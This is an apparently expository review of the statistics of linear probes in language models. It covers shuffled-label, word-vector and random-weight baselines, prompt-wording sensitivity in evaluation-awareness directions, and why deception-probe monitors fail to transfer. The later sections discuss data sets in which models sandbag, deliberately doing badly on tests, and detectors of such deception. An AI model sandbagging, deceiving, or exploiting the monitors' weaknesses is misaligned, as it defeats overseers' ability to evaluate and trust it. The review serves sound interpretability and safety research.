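The distance of the published score above the baseline, in standard deviations of the shuffled runs, is a better measure than the baseline as a percentage of the published score. A baseline at 70 per cent of the published score does not mean that 70 per cent of the score is noise and 30 per cent is evaluation awareness. Both figures are maxima over layers, which don't add up, and the two directions may reach theirs at different layers and by different features. For the smallest model, the published score is 2.07 standard deviations above the baseline with one presentation and 0.18 with the other. The shuffled scores have a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a published score has to exceed their average by about 0.06 to pass Noël's threshold of two standard deviations.

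By that standard, one of the four models passed with the system prompt, two others passed with the user's message, and none passed with both. So which models appeared to have a signal depended on an undocumented choice in the code.

Noël states that this "is not an emptiness claim". He is criticising a method of measurement, and the models may well represent being evaluated. He is also cautious about the largest model, whose published score falls below the baseline both times. This model's AUROC hardly varies between layers near its peak, and resampling the prompts moved the best layer across more than a third of the network. A score that depends on picking the best of several nearly equal layers is poorly determined, and he expects it to fall below its baseline some of the time.

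Noël repeated the comparison for refusal, using directions that separate harmful from harmless requests, which brought the total across both concepts to 11 comparisons. Only three passed the threshold of two standard deviations, which supports the caution. However, the excess over the baseline ranged from −0.9 to +2.9 standard deviations, with a median of +1.8. If the directions captured nothing more than meaningless labels do, the excess should scatter around zero. The comparisons are not independent, because they overlap in models and prompts, but a median this high suggests that many of the directions have some signal that each comparison is too noisy to confirm. The AUROCs for refusal are also close to 1.0, which leaves little room for the real direction to beat the baseline.

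Noël also traced the strong performance of directions with meaningless labels to the test prompts. The 200-odd prompts that count as tests are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the others are requests that real users typed. He trained a classifier on the counts of 725 words, without using any model's activations. It had an AUROC of 0.993 in five-fold cross-validation, with prompts that shared the same text kept in one fold. With shuffled labels the AUROC was 0.515 ± 0.046, and prompt length alone gave 0.595. Words such as "choice" and "would" pointed to a test, and "write", "message" and "me" to a real user.

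Any direction that responds to prompt format therefore separates these classes to some degree, even if it is unrelated to being evaluated. The word-count classifier has a nearly perfect score with the real labels and a score close to 0.5 with shuffled labels, so it easily passes the shuffling test even though word counts contain nothing a model has learned.

The refusal prompts show that easy classes are not the whole explanation. Word counts separated them equally well, at 0.993, and length alone gave 0.799, but the directions beat their baselines by similar margins in both data sets. Noël concludes that the important quantity is the margin relative to the spread of the baseline. He also warns against taking the 0.993 as evidence that word counts outperform the probe. The word-count classifier learned from the labels of the 400 prompts, whereas the probe's direction came from other questions,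 without those labels.

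## Decodable is not the same as learned: text-only and untrained-network baselines

As Noël's word-count classifier showed, a score can pass both of the checks described so far and still be no evidence of what a model has learned. Written out, the usual argument is:

1. A probe on the model's activations separates new sentences with the concept from new sentences without it.
2. The same procedure with shuffled labels does much worse.
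3. So the model has learned to represent the concept.

Steps 1 and 2 establish that something in the activations correlates with the labels. But a model computes its activations from the words, so any difference between the two sets of words can also appear in the activations. Step 3 therefore also requires that neither the words alone nor a network of the same design with random weights would give the same score.

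In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) trained linear probes to read chemical properties from the activations of SynFlowNet, a network that designs drug molecules step by step. For drug-likeness, the probe had an R² of 0.586. R² is the share of the variance in a quantity that the predictions explain, so it is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. A network of the same architecture with random weights gave 0.581, so training added almost nothing to the score. The other properties showed the same pattern. A S and colleagues concluded that the probes were reading how the network takes in atoms and bonds, which training does not affect. Shuffling the labels could not have revealed this, because it destroys the probe's score on both networks.

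### Static word vectors

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) is the most thorough test so far of the premise about words. Barenholtz reran four published analyses that had decoded places, dates, pain or emotions from a language model, using static word vectors in place of the model's activations.

A static word vector is a list of numbers, here 300, that stands for one word wherever it occurs. An algorithm learns the vectors from a large body of text and gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, such as "ache" and "hurt". Barenholtz used three published sets of vectors, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, and represented a sentence by the average of its words' vectors. No network processes the sentence, the average ignores word order, and "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit".

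Projecting such an average onto a direction v is simple arithmetic. If a sentence has L words with vectors e₁ to e_L, then

score = (v·e₁ + v·e₂ + … + v·e_L) / L.

A pain direction in this space gives every word a fixed pain score, and a sentence's score is the average over its words. Unlike a keyword count, it also scores words that never appeared in the training sentences. If "grief" is in the training folds and "mourning" is not, "mourning" still gets a high score because its vector is close to that of "grief".

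### Pain

For pain, Barenholtz used sentences from Tagliabue and colleagues that contrast five kinds of pain with five kinds of control. He built the direction with their method, recomputed the denoising within each training fold, and averaged the five-fold AUROC over 20 random assignments of sentences to folds. The keyword figures come from an independent review of the pain study, in which several classifiers based on surface features of the text were tried and the best was reported. The last column converts the S2 AUROC to Cohen's d, assuming normally distributed scores.

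| | Held-out AUROC, S1 (template) | Held-out AUROC, S2 (natural wording) | d for S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword counts | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| GloVe | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.47 |
| Word2Vec | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.57 |
| fastText | 0.79 | 0.88 | 1.65 |
| 25 language models | 0.85–0.94 | 0.91–1.00 (median 0.98) | 1.90 and above (median 2.90) |

The review concluded from the keyword figures that the separation was not lexical. Barenholtz replies that this holds only for surface features, because static vectors close about half the gap between keyword counts and the language models. That is right for AUROC, but measured by d, which does not compress differences near the ceiling, the static vectors close only 30 to 39 per cent of the gap to the median model. The median language model is clearly better than any word-vector average. The weakest, with an AUROC of 0.91, is harder to distinguish from fastText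 at 0.88, because the margin of error with 200 sentences is about 0.04 for an AUROC near 0.9, and because each language model's score comes from the best of many layers.

The language models have a clearer advantage on sentences about intense positive experiences (the "arousal set"). Tagliabue and colleagues report that their pain directions separate pain from these sentences in every model. The S2 direction from static vectors reaches an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.71, and the S1 direction does not reliably separate pain from either the arousal set or everyday statements (0.44 to 0.60). Words for intense pleasure and intense pain apparently occur in similar contexts, and the language models distinguish them in a way that averaging static vectors does not. The language models' pain direction also overlaps more with sadness, with an average cosine of 0.38 against 0.10 to 0.19 for the static vectors.

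Other tests don't distinguish the language models from the static averages. One uses the "numb" sentences, which describe injuries without felt pain. On a scale where pain sentences average about +0.7 and the controls about −0.7, the language models put the numb sentences between −0.4 and +0.3. The three static averages put them at −0.07, −0.38 and −0.67. The last score, from fastText, is almost exactly the control average, so fastText passes the test better than any of the language models. This can't come from understanding the negation, because fastText's average ignores word order. Most likely, the words people use to describe numbness have low pain scores themselves.

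The evidence that the direction is specific to pain has a similar weakness. Tagliabue and colleagues first reported a low cosine between the pain direction and a fear direction (0.12 on average). But the pain direction subtracts the average of the controls, and a fifth of the controls are fear sentences, so the subtraction pushes the two directions apart. In a later version of the paper, they rebuilt both directions against neutral sentences only, and the cosine rose to 0.58. With static vectors, the same change raises the cosine from between −0.01 and 0.05 to between 0.54 and 0.61. Word averages and the choice of controls can therefore produce either a low or a high cosine between pain and fear.

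Tagliabue and colleagues also found that models with 2 billion parameters separate pain about as well as models with 72 billion, and base models about as well as instruction-tuned ones. They infer that the pain direction emerges in pre-training and does not require a large model. If most of the signal lies in which words occur together, a small model should pick it up, so the finding fits Barenholtz's explanation as well as theirs.

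### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that linear probes could predict the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures from Llama-2's activations on their names. Depending on model size, R² was 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death. They took this as evidence that language models learn more than superficial statistics.

Barenholtz tested static word vectors on the same 39,585 places and 37,539 people, with the same training and test split. The average of the word vectors in a name predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. He shows how spelling conventions and place vocabulary can encode a map. Names of eastern places have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", names of western places to the names of American universities, and names of southern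 places to "dengue".

Some of the language models' lead comes from identifying which place or person a name refers to. To test this, Barenholtz added vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector, so two towns with the same name have different vectors. The table covers the test items that have a Wikipedia2Vec vector.

| | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
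|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Article vectors match Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on the R² for coordinates, and are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B on year of death. Pythia's median error for places is half that of the article vectors, even though the R² is the same, because R² depends mostly on the few places that a probe puts very far from where they are. The article vectors also have advantages that the language models lack, because Barenholtz supplies the right article for each name and the places in the data set come from Wikipedia. He calls the vectors an existence proof, not a competitor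 of matched capacity.

The probes mostly recover the country or the century. A predictor given only a place's true country, which outputs that country's average coordinates, has an R² of 0.96 to 0.97, better than any of the models. Predicting year of death from the century gives an R² of 1.00. With a random split, places from the same country are in both the training and the test set, much like the paraphrases discussed earlier. When Barenholtz held out each continent in turn, every representation, including those from both language models, did worse than predicting the average. The Llama-2 probe missed the longitude of places in the Americas by a median of 152 degrees.

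The language models have some advantages that word associations don't explain. When Barenholtz held out whole periods of history, Llama-2 had an R² of 0.19 for year of death and Pythia 0.11, while GloVe and Word2Vec were below zero. After he removed country identity from Llama-2's activations, a probe still ordered places within a country, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing everything that static vectors could predict lowered these only to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2's activations contain some within-country geographical information that the static vectors lack.

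### Emotions

The fourth case is a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues, which Hollowell replicated on Gemma. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, and told it not to use the emotion's name or direct synonyms, so that a direction built from the stories would capture the concept and not the word. Because they did not release the stories, Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that someone else had generated with the same prompt and a smaller model, and held out a quarter of the topics.

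Averaged word vectors separated each emotion from the other eleven with a mean AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, and picked the right one of the twelve 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for always naming the most common emotion. Directions built without any stories, by taking the static vector of a word such as "desperate" and subtracting the average vector of the other eleven emotion words, had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80. Forbidding a word evidently leaves in place the words that usually appear near it. One of the published stories about desperation has a man who has lost his job and his wife and is about to be arrested, and a writer would need words associated with desperation to describe that.

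The ban might have worked better on text that wasn't written to satisfy it. Barenholtz checked this with Reddit comments that human readers had labelled with 27 emotions. Static vectors had a mean AUROC of 0.79 to 0.82, and removing every comment with an emotion word or a synonym lowered it by only about one point, so avoiding a word doesn't control for its associations. He compares these scores with chance and not with a language model on the same text, so they don't show how much a language model would add.

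### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The scanner makes thousands of measurements, and the standard analysis did not correct for testing so many.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, a 2018 language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the network and averaged the activations over each sentence. Some principal components correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05 without correction. About one test in twenty reaches that threshold by chance, so these correlations are directly equivalent to the salmon result, and a correction would remove them. A simple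 probe on the same activations also had non-trivial cross-validated accuracy, though with 300 sentences that could still be partly luck.

A larger experiment in the paper's appendix indicates that the result is not just luck. The experimenters used 1,000 sentences, ten-fold cross-validation and 100 random versions of BERT. They calculated the p-value with the same formula as for shuffled labels, replacing shuffled runs with random networks. At every layer, the pretrained network beat guessing by a wide margin but was not significantly better than the random versions. At a threshold of 5 per cent, that means at least five of the 100 random networks matched or beat the trained one. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the trained network's lead grew towards the later layers and the test may have been too noisy to detect a difference. But researchers who compared the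 same accuracies only with 50 per cent would have reported a learned sentiment representation at every layer.

Two more experiments gave less extreme results. For parts of speech, probes did better on the pretrained network than on the random versions only in the middle layers. For the coordinates of places, the experimenters used a small Pythia model, kept its trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token before the first layer), and randomized the layers above. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced it to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

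*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) is about finding interpretable features in single coordinates of a model's activations. It includes an untrained control for three recent open models, which gives a sense of how much signal an untrained language model can supply.

| Model | AUROC, random weights | AUROC, trained | Share of the trained score's margin over 0.5 that random weights give |
|---|---|---|---|
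| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 36% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 52% |

Each random score comes from a single draw of the weights, so small differences between the rows mean little. Training clearly matters here, but comparing with 0.5 would make its contribution look about 1.6 to 2.1 times as large as it was.

### Why random weights work so well

Part of the explanation is that an untrained network still receives the words. Suppose each word has a random embedding e of D numbers, and the researcher averages the embeddings over the sentence. As with static vectors, a linear probe with direction v then scores the sentence by averaging v·e over its words. If the texts contain no more than D different words, their random embeddings are almost certainly linearly independent, so v can be chosen to give each word any score. A linear probe on these averages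 can imitate any linear classifier based on word frequencies. A few hundred short sentences may well use fewer than 1,000 different words, and most current models have several thousand coordinates. The later layers of an untrained network scramble this information but don't remove all of it.

This also explains how the baselines differ. A probe on random embeddings can use only words that appeared in its training sentences. A probe on static vectors can also use related words, but only a probe on the full model can use how the words combine.

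Kutluozen and colleagues give a more general reason, which doesn't depend on counting words. A random nonlinear network turns an input into many arbitrary functions of that input. If there are enough of them, a weighted sum can approximate nearly any smooth function of the input, in the same way that a sum of enough waves can approximate a curve. Their version of the theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, some linear readout recovers k hidden quantities with a total average squared error of at most ε, provided that

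number of random features ≥ k K² R² / (ε δ).

K is the largest value a feature can take, and R measures how complicated the hidden quantities are as functions of the input. With one quantity, K = 1, R = 2, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula requires 800 features, fewer than a typical model layer has.

The theorem promises that a good readout exists, not that a probe will find it from 200 sentences. Held-out scores still limit what an untrained network can appear to do, and R can be enormous. Take four statements, two true and two false:

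- "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy"
- "Paris is in Italy" and "Rome is in France"

The two true statements pair Paris with France and Rome with Italy, and the two false ones swap the countries. Both pairs of statements contain the same words, so their average scores are equal whatever score a dictionary gives each word. The effect size d is therefore exactly 0, and no classifier that averages word scores can get all four statements right. A probe on an untrained network might memorise which cities and countries go together, but the random weights contain no information about which country a new city belongs to. If a probe classifies statements about new cities correctly on a balanced set like this, it has found something that the model learned.

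The static vectors for "Paris" and "France" are closer than those for "Paris" and "Italy", so a baseline that measured the similarity of the two words could solve the task without a language model. Barenholtz therefore describes his averages as a lower bound on what word associations can do. If a text-only baseline fails, we learn only that its particular way of using the words isn't enough.

### Forward and reverse R²

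Since a random network can pass the usual test, Kutluozen and colleagues add a test in the opposite direction. Forward R² is the ordinary probe score, which measures how well a linear map predicts the hidden quantities z from the activations f. Reverse R² measures how well a linear map predicts the activations from the hidden quantities:

forward R² = 1 − (squared error in predicting z from f) / (variance of z)

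reverse R² = 1 − (squared error in predicting f from z) / (total variance of f)

Reverse R² is the share of the activations' total variance that the concept accounts for. Suppose 2 of 100 coordinates contain the hidden quantities, the other 98 contain unrelated quantities, and each coordinate has variance 1. Forward R² is 1, because a probe can read the two coordinates and ignore the rest. Reverse R² is 2/100, or 0.02.

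In the simulation described earlier, a two-layer network receives 256 random wave functions of two hidden numbers. Kutluozen and colleagues compared networks with random weights to networks trained to report the two numbers. Forward R² for the random network reached about 1 at roughly 100 features, as it did for the trained network. With 1,024 features, reverse R² was 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights, 0.78 for one trained without the penalty, and about 0.2 for the random one. Forward R² was about 1 for all three, so a probe can't distinguish them.

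For the running example, both measures follow from the set-up. Coding the two classes as +1 and −1 and allowing unlimited data, forward R² is 0.5 in any number of dimensions, because the difference between the classes and the noise contribute equal variance along the best direction. Reverse R² is 1/(1 + D), which is 0.02 for D = 50 and 0.0002 for D = 4,096. More generally, if r is the typical d of a random direction, then for two equally large classes

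reverse R² = r² / (r² + 4).

The random-direction baseline in the previous section therefore measures the same thing as reverse R². Noël's average folded AUROC of 0.599 for random directions corresponds to an r of about 0.44, so roughly 5 per cent of the variation in those activations was associated with the difference between test prompts and real requests.

Kutluozen and colleagues then applied the measures to DINOv3, a vision model that learns from images without labels. They drew scenes of four people and two animals and tried to decode each figure's position. Forward R² was 0.88 for the pretrained model and 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. Much of that gap came from the probe's fixed penalty on large weights, which hurts random features more because they vary less. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the random network reached 0.66. An untrained baseline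 will be too weak unless the probe is tuned for it. Reverse R² was 0.18 for the pretrained model and 0.02 for the random one, a much larger ratio than for forward R².

But reverse R² doesn't reliably detect learning. On two standard sets of test images, the pretrained model had a higher forward R² than the random one but a lower reverse R². Within the DINOv3 family, positions were easier to decode from the larger models but accounted for a smaller share of their variance. A model that represents thousands of things can't devote much variance to any one of them, and pain is presumably a small part of what a language model represents. A low reverse R² means that the concept isn't one of the main axes along which the activations vary, but the model may still have learned it.

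### What a gap over an untrained network shows

Defenders of probing can reply that probes usually do better on trained networks than on untrained ones, and that the difference is evidence of learning. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) bases its method on this difference. It studies whether models work out who did what to whom in a sentence, and it distinguishes decodable information, which a probe can read, from emergent information, which is encoded in the pretrained weights. It measures emergence by how much better a probe does on the pretrained network than on one with the same architecture and random weights.

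If the same probe, tuned equally well, is more accurate on the trained network than on many randomized ones, training made the concept easier for that probe to decode. The meaning of this gap depends on which parts of the network the researcher randomizes.

| What stays trained | What a gap over this baseline shows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Training somewhere in the network, possibly only in its word embeddings, made the concept easier to read |
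| The token embeddings | The layers above the embeddings add something |
| Everything up to an earlier point in training | Later training adds something |

In the small Pythia model, much of what a probe could read about geographic coordinates was already in the token embeddings. A comparison with a fully random network would therefore have attributed information in the embeddings to the whole model. The semantic-role experiments use an even stricter baseline, a random network whose token embeddings are first trained on the task itself.

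A probe on a trained network can also beat one on an untrained network and still only tie one on static word vectors, because training teaches the network which words go together, and static vectors capture this too. Passing one baseline is therefore little evidence that a probe will pass the other.

### Word statistics are learned too

Static vectors are also learned, GloVe from 6 billion tokens of text and Word2Vec from about 100 billion. If averaged GloVe vectors separate pain from fear, it is because people write about the two differently and the training algorithm captured that difference. Someone could accept all of Barenholtz's numbers and conclude that both language models and GloVe have learned to represent pain.

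Theoretical work gives this reply some support. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) try to explain why the months of the year form a circle in models' activations and why a linear probe can read the latitude and longitude of cities. How often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues prove that this symmetry produces the circle in word-embedding models, and find that their predictions match large language models. The circle remains even when they delete every sentence that mentions two months together. They attribute this to a hidden variable, which for months would be the time of year, that affects how often each month occurs with many other words. On this account, the calendar shapes word statistics, so a model that recovers the circle has recovered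 something about the calendar.

Part of the dispute is over what "representation" should mean. In a weak sense, a model represents pain if training has organised its activations so that descriptions of pain can be separated from other descriptions. Static word vectors meet that standard, and the language models meet it better. In a stronger sense, the model must work out from the whole sentence who is in pain and whether the pain is real. Averaged word vectors can't do this, because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average. Tagliabue and colleagues need the stronger sense, because their definition requires a representation of pain as something happening now and "to me". A table of 400,000 fixed vectors can't represent anything as happening to itself, so any result that the table reproduces is not evidence for that part of their claim.

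*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) gives some direct evidence that language models do more with context than static vectors can. It measures how much two models agree about which words are similar. Language models agreed with each other substantially more than with Word2Vec or GloVe at every layer. They also agreed more when they read the words in real contexts than in scrambled ones, and that gap widened in the deeper layers. This shows that context shapes the models' activations in a consistent way, but not that any particular concept, such as pain, depends on context.

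Barenholtz says that language models' advantage over static vectors could come from a richer set of word associations or from something of a different kind, and that his comparisons can't fully separate the two. He doesn't claim that language models lack internal models of the world. The largest language model he ran was Llama-2-7B, and larger ones may have more of whatever static vectors lack.

### Is a text classifier a fair rival?

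A baseline that learns from the labels can have an advantage over the probe, as Noël warned about his own word-count classifier.

The objection doesn't apply to the pain comparison, because the static vectors and the language models were tested with the same labels, the same kind of direction and five-fold cross-validation. If anything, the comparison favours the language models, because it uses their best layer. For places and dates, Barenholtz also checked whether the language models do better only because they have thousands of coordinates and the static vectors have 300. Reducing Llama-2's activations to 300 principal components lowered R² by only 0.01 to 0.02, so the size of the activations doesn't explain why it does better.

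A baseline can also score too well because its inputs contain the answer. A S and colleagues compared their probes with a classifier that used counts of atoms and rings. Some of the properties they wanted to predict were counts, so they removed the matching column each time. The same problem arises with sentences if a researcher labels as "pain" every sentence that contains one of ten words. A classifier that counts words will then score perfectly, so no language model could do better.

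Even if a text-only baseline matches the probe in a fair comparison, this doesn't show that the model relies on word associations. If certain words go together with pain in the data set, a model that represents pain and a table of word scores will both separate the sentences. The probe's accuracy is then no reason to prefer either explanation, and telling them apart requires a data set in which those words and pain vary separately.

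Some researchers set a minimum margin over the text-only baseline. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), a study of how moral distinctions become readable during pre-training, requires its probe on one data set to beat a classifier based on weighted word counts by at least 10 percentage points of accuracy. With 200 test sentences, a gap of that size would usually be larger than the margin of error. But if word counts already classify more than 90 per cent of the sentences correctly, no probe can pass. Probably no probe could pass such a test on Noël's evaluation prompts, on which word counts had an AUROC of 0.993.

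## New prompts, new datasets and whether the model uses the direction

When researchers say that a direction generalises, they can mean that it still separates the classes in any of three situations:

1. on new sentences from the same set, which the same people wrote to the same recipe
2. on new wordings of the same contrast, for example when "you are being tested" becomes "a supervisor is reading this transcript"
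3. on a new data set, which other people built with a different format and often for a different purpose

Cross-validation draws every fold from the same dataset, so it tests only whether a probe generalises to new sentences from that dataset. The baselines in the previous sections have the same limit. A direction can beat shuffled labels, word counts and an untrained network on one set of prompts and still fail when the prompts are reworded. Even a direction that works on every dataset may play no part in how the model behaves, and researchers can find that out only by intervening on the activations.

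### New wordings of the same contrast

Noël's main experiment measured how much a direction for evaluation awareness depends on the wording of the prompts. He wrote six texts telling a model that it is being evaluated and six telling it that it is in ordinary use. He combined them into 36 pairs and wrapped each pair around the same task text, so any difference between two directions had to come from the wording.

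He then built a difference-of-means direction from each pair of texts in ten models. Two directions built from the same pair on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Two directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

The cosine of 0.9995 between halves is less impressive than it looks, because the task text is identical on both sides of the contrast and most of its influence cancels in the subtraction. A single task gave a direction with a cosine of 0.9925 to the full one. With Manek's released prompts, whose wording varies between questions, a single question gave a cosine of only 0.138, and two halves of the set had a cosine of 0.931. High agreement between halves can therefore result just from holding the wording fixed.

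The 0.37 is an average over pairs of directions that share one text and pairs that share neither. Noël attributes 27.3 per cent of the variance among the 36 directions to a part they all share, 39.9 per cent to the evaluation text and 31.5 per cent to the deployment text. Two directions should then have a cosine of about 0.67 if they share only the evaluation text, 0.59 if they share only the deployment text and 0.27 if they share neither. Of the 35 other directions, five share a given direction's evaluation text, five share its deployment text and 25 share neither. The expected average is therefore 0.375, which matches the measured figure. For two laboratories that write their prompts independently, 0.27 is the more relevant number.

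The wording also changed the conclusions about model size. For each pair, Noël scored the four Qwen2.5 models as before, by the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, and correlated the score with the logarithm of the parameter count. The three pairs in the table use the same evaluation text, which describes a supervised trial monitored by an oversight team.

| Deployment text describes | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | Correlation with size |
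|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A production service answering an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Chaudhary and colleagues reported that the score rises with model size, and Manek reported the opposite. Both correlations fall within this range, so the choice of prompt alone could explain the disagreement.

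A correlation over four models is very noisy, and random slopes would also have mixed signs. To check this, Noël split the test prompts into halves and computed each pair's slope on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, so most of the variation between wordings is repeatable. He also repeated the experiment on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2, and the correlations again took both signs. They were positive for 67 per cent of pairs on Qwen3 and 83 per cent on OLMo-2, so a researcher who picked one wording would get a negative correlation about one time in three on Qwen3 and one time in six on OLMo-2.

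More test prompts would not fix this. Noël borrows a formula from educational testing, which has long dealt with scores that depend on who sets the exam:

reliability = M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/kn).

M is the variance between models, W is the variance from different wordings favouring different models, I is the corresponding variance from items, and R is the remaining variance. The researcher averages over k wordings and n blocks of items. Reliability is 1 if the score ranks the models the same way however the researcher sets up the test, and 0.80 is a conventional minimum. With one wording and one block of items, as in published practice, Noël estimated a reliability of 0.018. Unlimited items would raise this to 0.021, and unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54. About nine wordings would reach 0.80 only if the models differed as much as the published scores suggest.

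These estimates rest on four models, and the corresponding figures for the other two families reached 0.263, so the exact values are rough. Noël also chose the 36 pairs himself, and a more uniform set would have produced less variation. But the usual method doesn't specify which wording to use, and each published study used only one.

Directions for other concepts may change less when the prompts are reworded. Tagliabue and colleagues built one pain direction from template sentences and one from natural sentences, and the two had an average cosine of 0.61 across their 25 models. With static word vectors, the cosine was only 0.14 to 0.30. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) built pain directions from first-person and third-person versions of the same sentences in three models and found cosines of 0.63 to 0.73 between them. The first-person direction separated third-person pain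 from its controls with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97. Both tests keep the same categories of pain and the same authors, so they are milder than Noël's.

### New data sets

The organisation Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for linear probes that tell honest from deceptive responses by Llama-3.3-70B. In 2026 an independent researcher published a transfer test of the same approach as a forum post. He or she first recomputed Apollo's nine published values from the released scores and got the same numbers. The test itself used five smaller models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and three of Apollo's data sets:

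- role-playing, with 84 honest and 203 deceptive dialogues
- insider trading, with 80 honest and 91 deceptive dialogues
- sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, with 512 honest and 420 deceptive dialogues

The researcher averaged the activations over each response and trained a logistic regression probe on one data set at a time. The mean AUROC on held-out dialogues from the same data set was between 0.88 and 0.91. The researcher then tested each probe on the other two data sets, which made 30 tests over the five models. The mean AUROC across these tests was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

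The average includes five tests in which probes trained on role-playing had AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging, so they consistently ranked the deceptive answers below the honest ones. The other 25 tests averaged about 0.52. Multiplying the scores by −1 would raise the five low AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but a monitor's operator would need labelled examples from the new data set to know that the sign had to change. Folding the AUROC, as some of the studies above do, would have counted these failures as successes.

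A probe can fail this way even if it has found something real. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, one for deception and one for playfulness, that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. In data set A, deceptive answers average 1 higher on deception and 2 higher on playfulness than honest ones, because the deception happens in games. In data set B, they average 1 higher on deception and 2 lower on playfulness. With unlimited data, the difference of means from A is (1, 2), with length √5.

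- On new sentences from A, d is √5 = 2.24 and the AUROC is 0.94.
- On B, d is (1 × 1 − 2 × 2)/√5 = −1.34 and the AUROC is 0.17.

This is the Δ cos θ rule from the running example, with θ now the angle between the two data sets' differences of means. Cross-validation within A can't reveal a negative cosine, however many folds it has. Averaging the directions from A and B gives (1, 0), which has a d of 1 on both data sets. This averaged direction detects deception much better than A's own direction, although it scores worse on A.

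The forum test provides limited evidence about deception probes in general. The 70-billion-parameter model wrote all the responses, and the small models only read them without lying themselves, so the probes may never have had a deceptive state to find. The data sets also differ in format, since the role-playing dialogues are free-form and the sandbagging answers are multiple choice. Probes on sandbagging reached 0.99 to 1.00 on held-out dialogues even in the smallest model, which suggests an easy surface cue.

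The 30 tests are not independent, because they come from six ordered pairs of data sets and all five models read the same text. The researcher had set a minimum AUROC of 0.94 for a preliminary check, got 0.9365, and went ahead, which was reasonable and openly reported. The test is unreviewed and does not cover Apollo's original model, but it shows that a probe can have a held-out AUROC near 0.9 and still not transfer at all.

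Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found similar fragility in separate experiments on models of four sizes. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. When Kumar added restyled examples to the training data, the mean AUROC recovered to about 0.98, even on styles the probes had not seen, so part of the failure came from narrow training data and can be fixed. Transfer between domains still failed. Kumar ruled out a mismatch of layers and attributes this failure to the geometry of the activations. A single direction recovered an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more dimensions recovered the signal consistently. Probes may well be able to detect deception in these models even if no single direction represents it.

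### The capitulation study, step by step

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) read a direction and then removed it. They studied capitulation, in which a model answers correctly, the user objects, and the model switches to a wrong answer. They tested eight Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and fixed their hypotheses and thresholds before collecting data.

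1. Each model answered 568 factual questions, and they kept the ones it got right. The user then objected in one of four ways, such as plain doubt or an appeal to an expert, with five paraphrases of each.
2. Another language model graded the second answer. If the model had switched to a wrong answer, the episode counted as a flip, and if it had kept the right one, as a hold.
3. They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model wrote its second answer. Within each question that had produced both outcomes, they subtracted the average hold activation from the average flip activation, and then averaged over questions. Subtracting within questions keeps the direction from separating hard questions from easy ones.
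4. They scored the direction by grouped cross-validation, with one question per fold.
5. They shuffled the flip and hold labels within each question 20 times and repeated the procedure. A direction passed if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and exceeded the shuffled average by two standard deviations.
6. As a positive control, they ran the same pipeline on a difference that certainly exists, between episodes with and without an objection. The AUROC was 1.000 in all eight models, so a failure on capitulation was unlikely to be a bug.

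Only the three models with at least 7 billion parameters reached 0.70. Four of the five smaller models still beat their shuffled-label thresholds, so Aamir and Bin Adil would have reported a capitulation direction in seven of the eight models if they had relied on significance alone.

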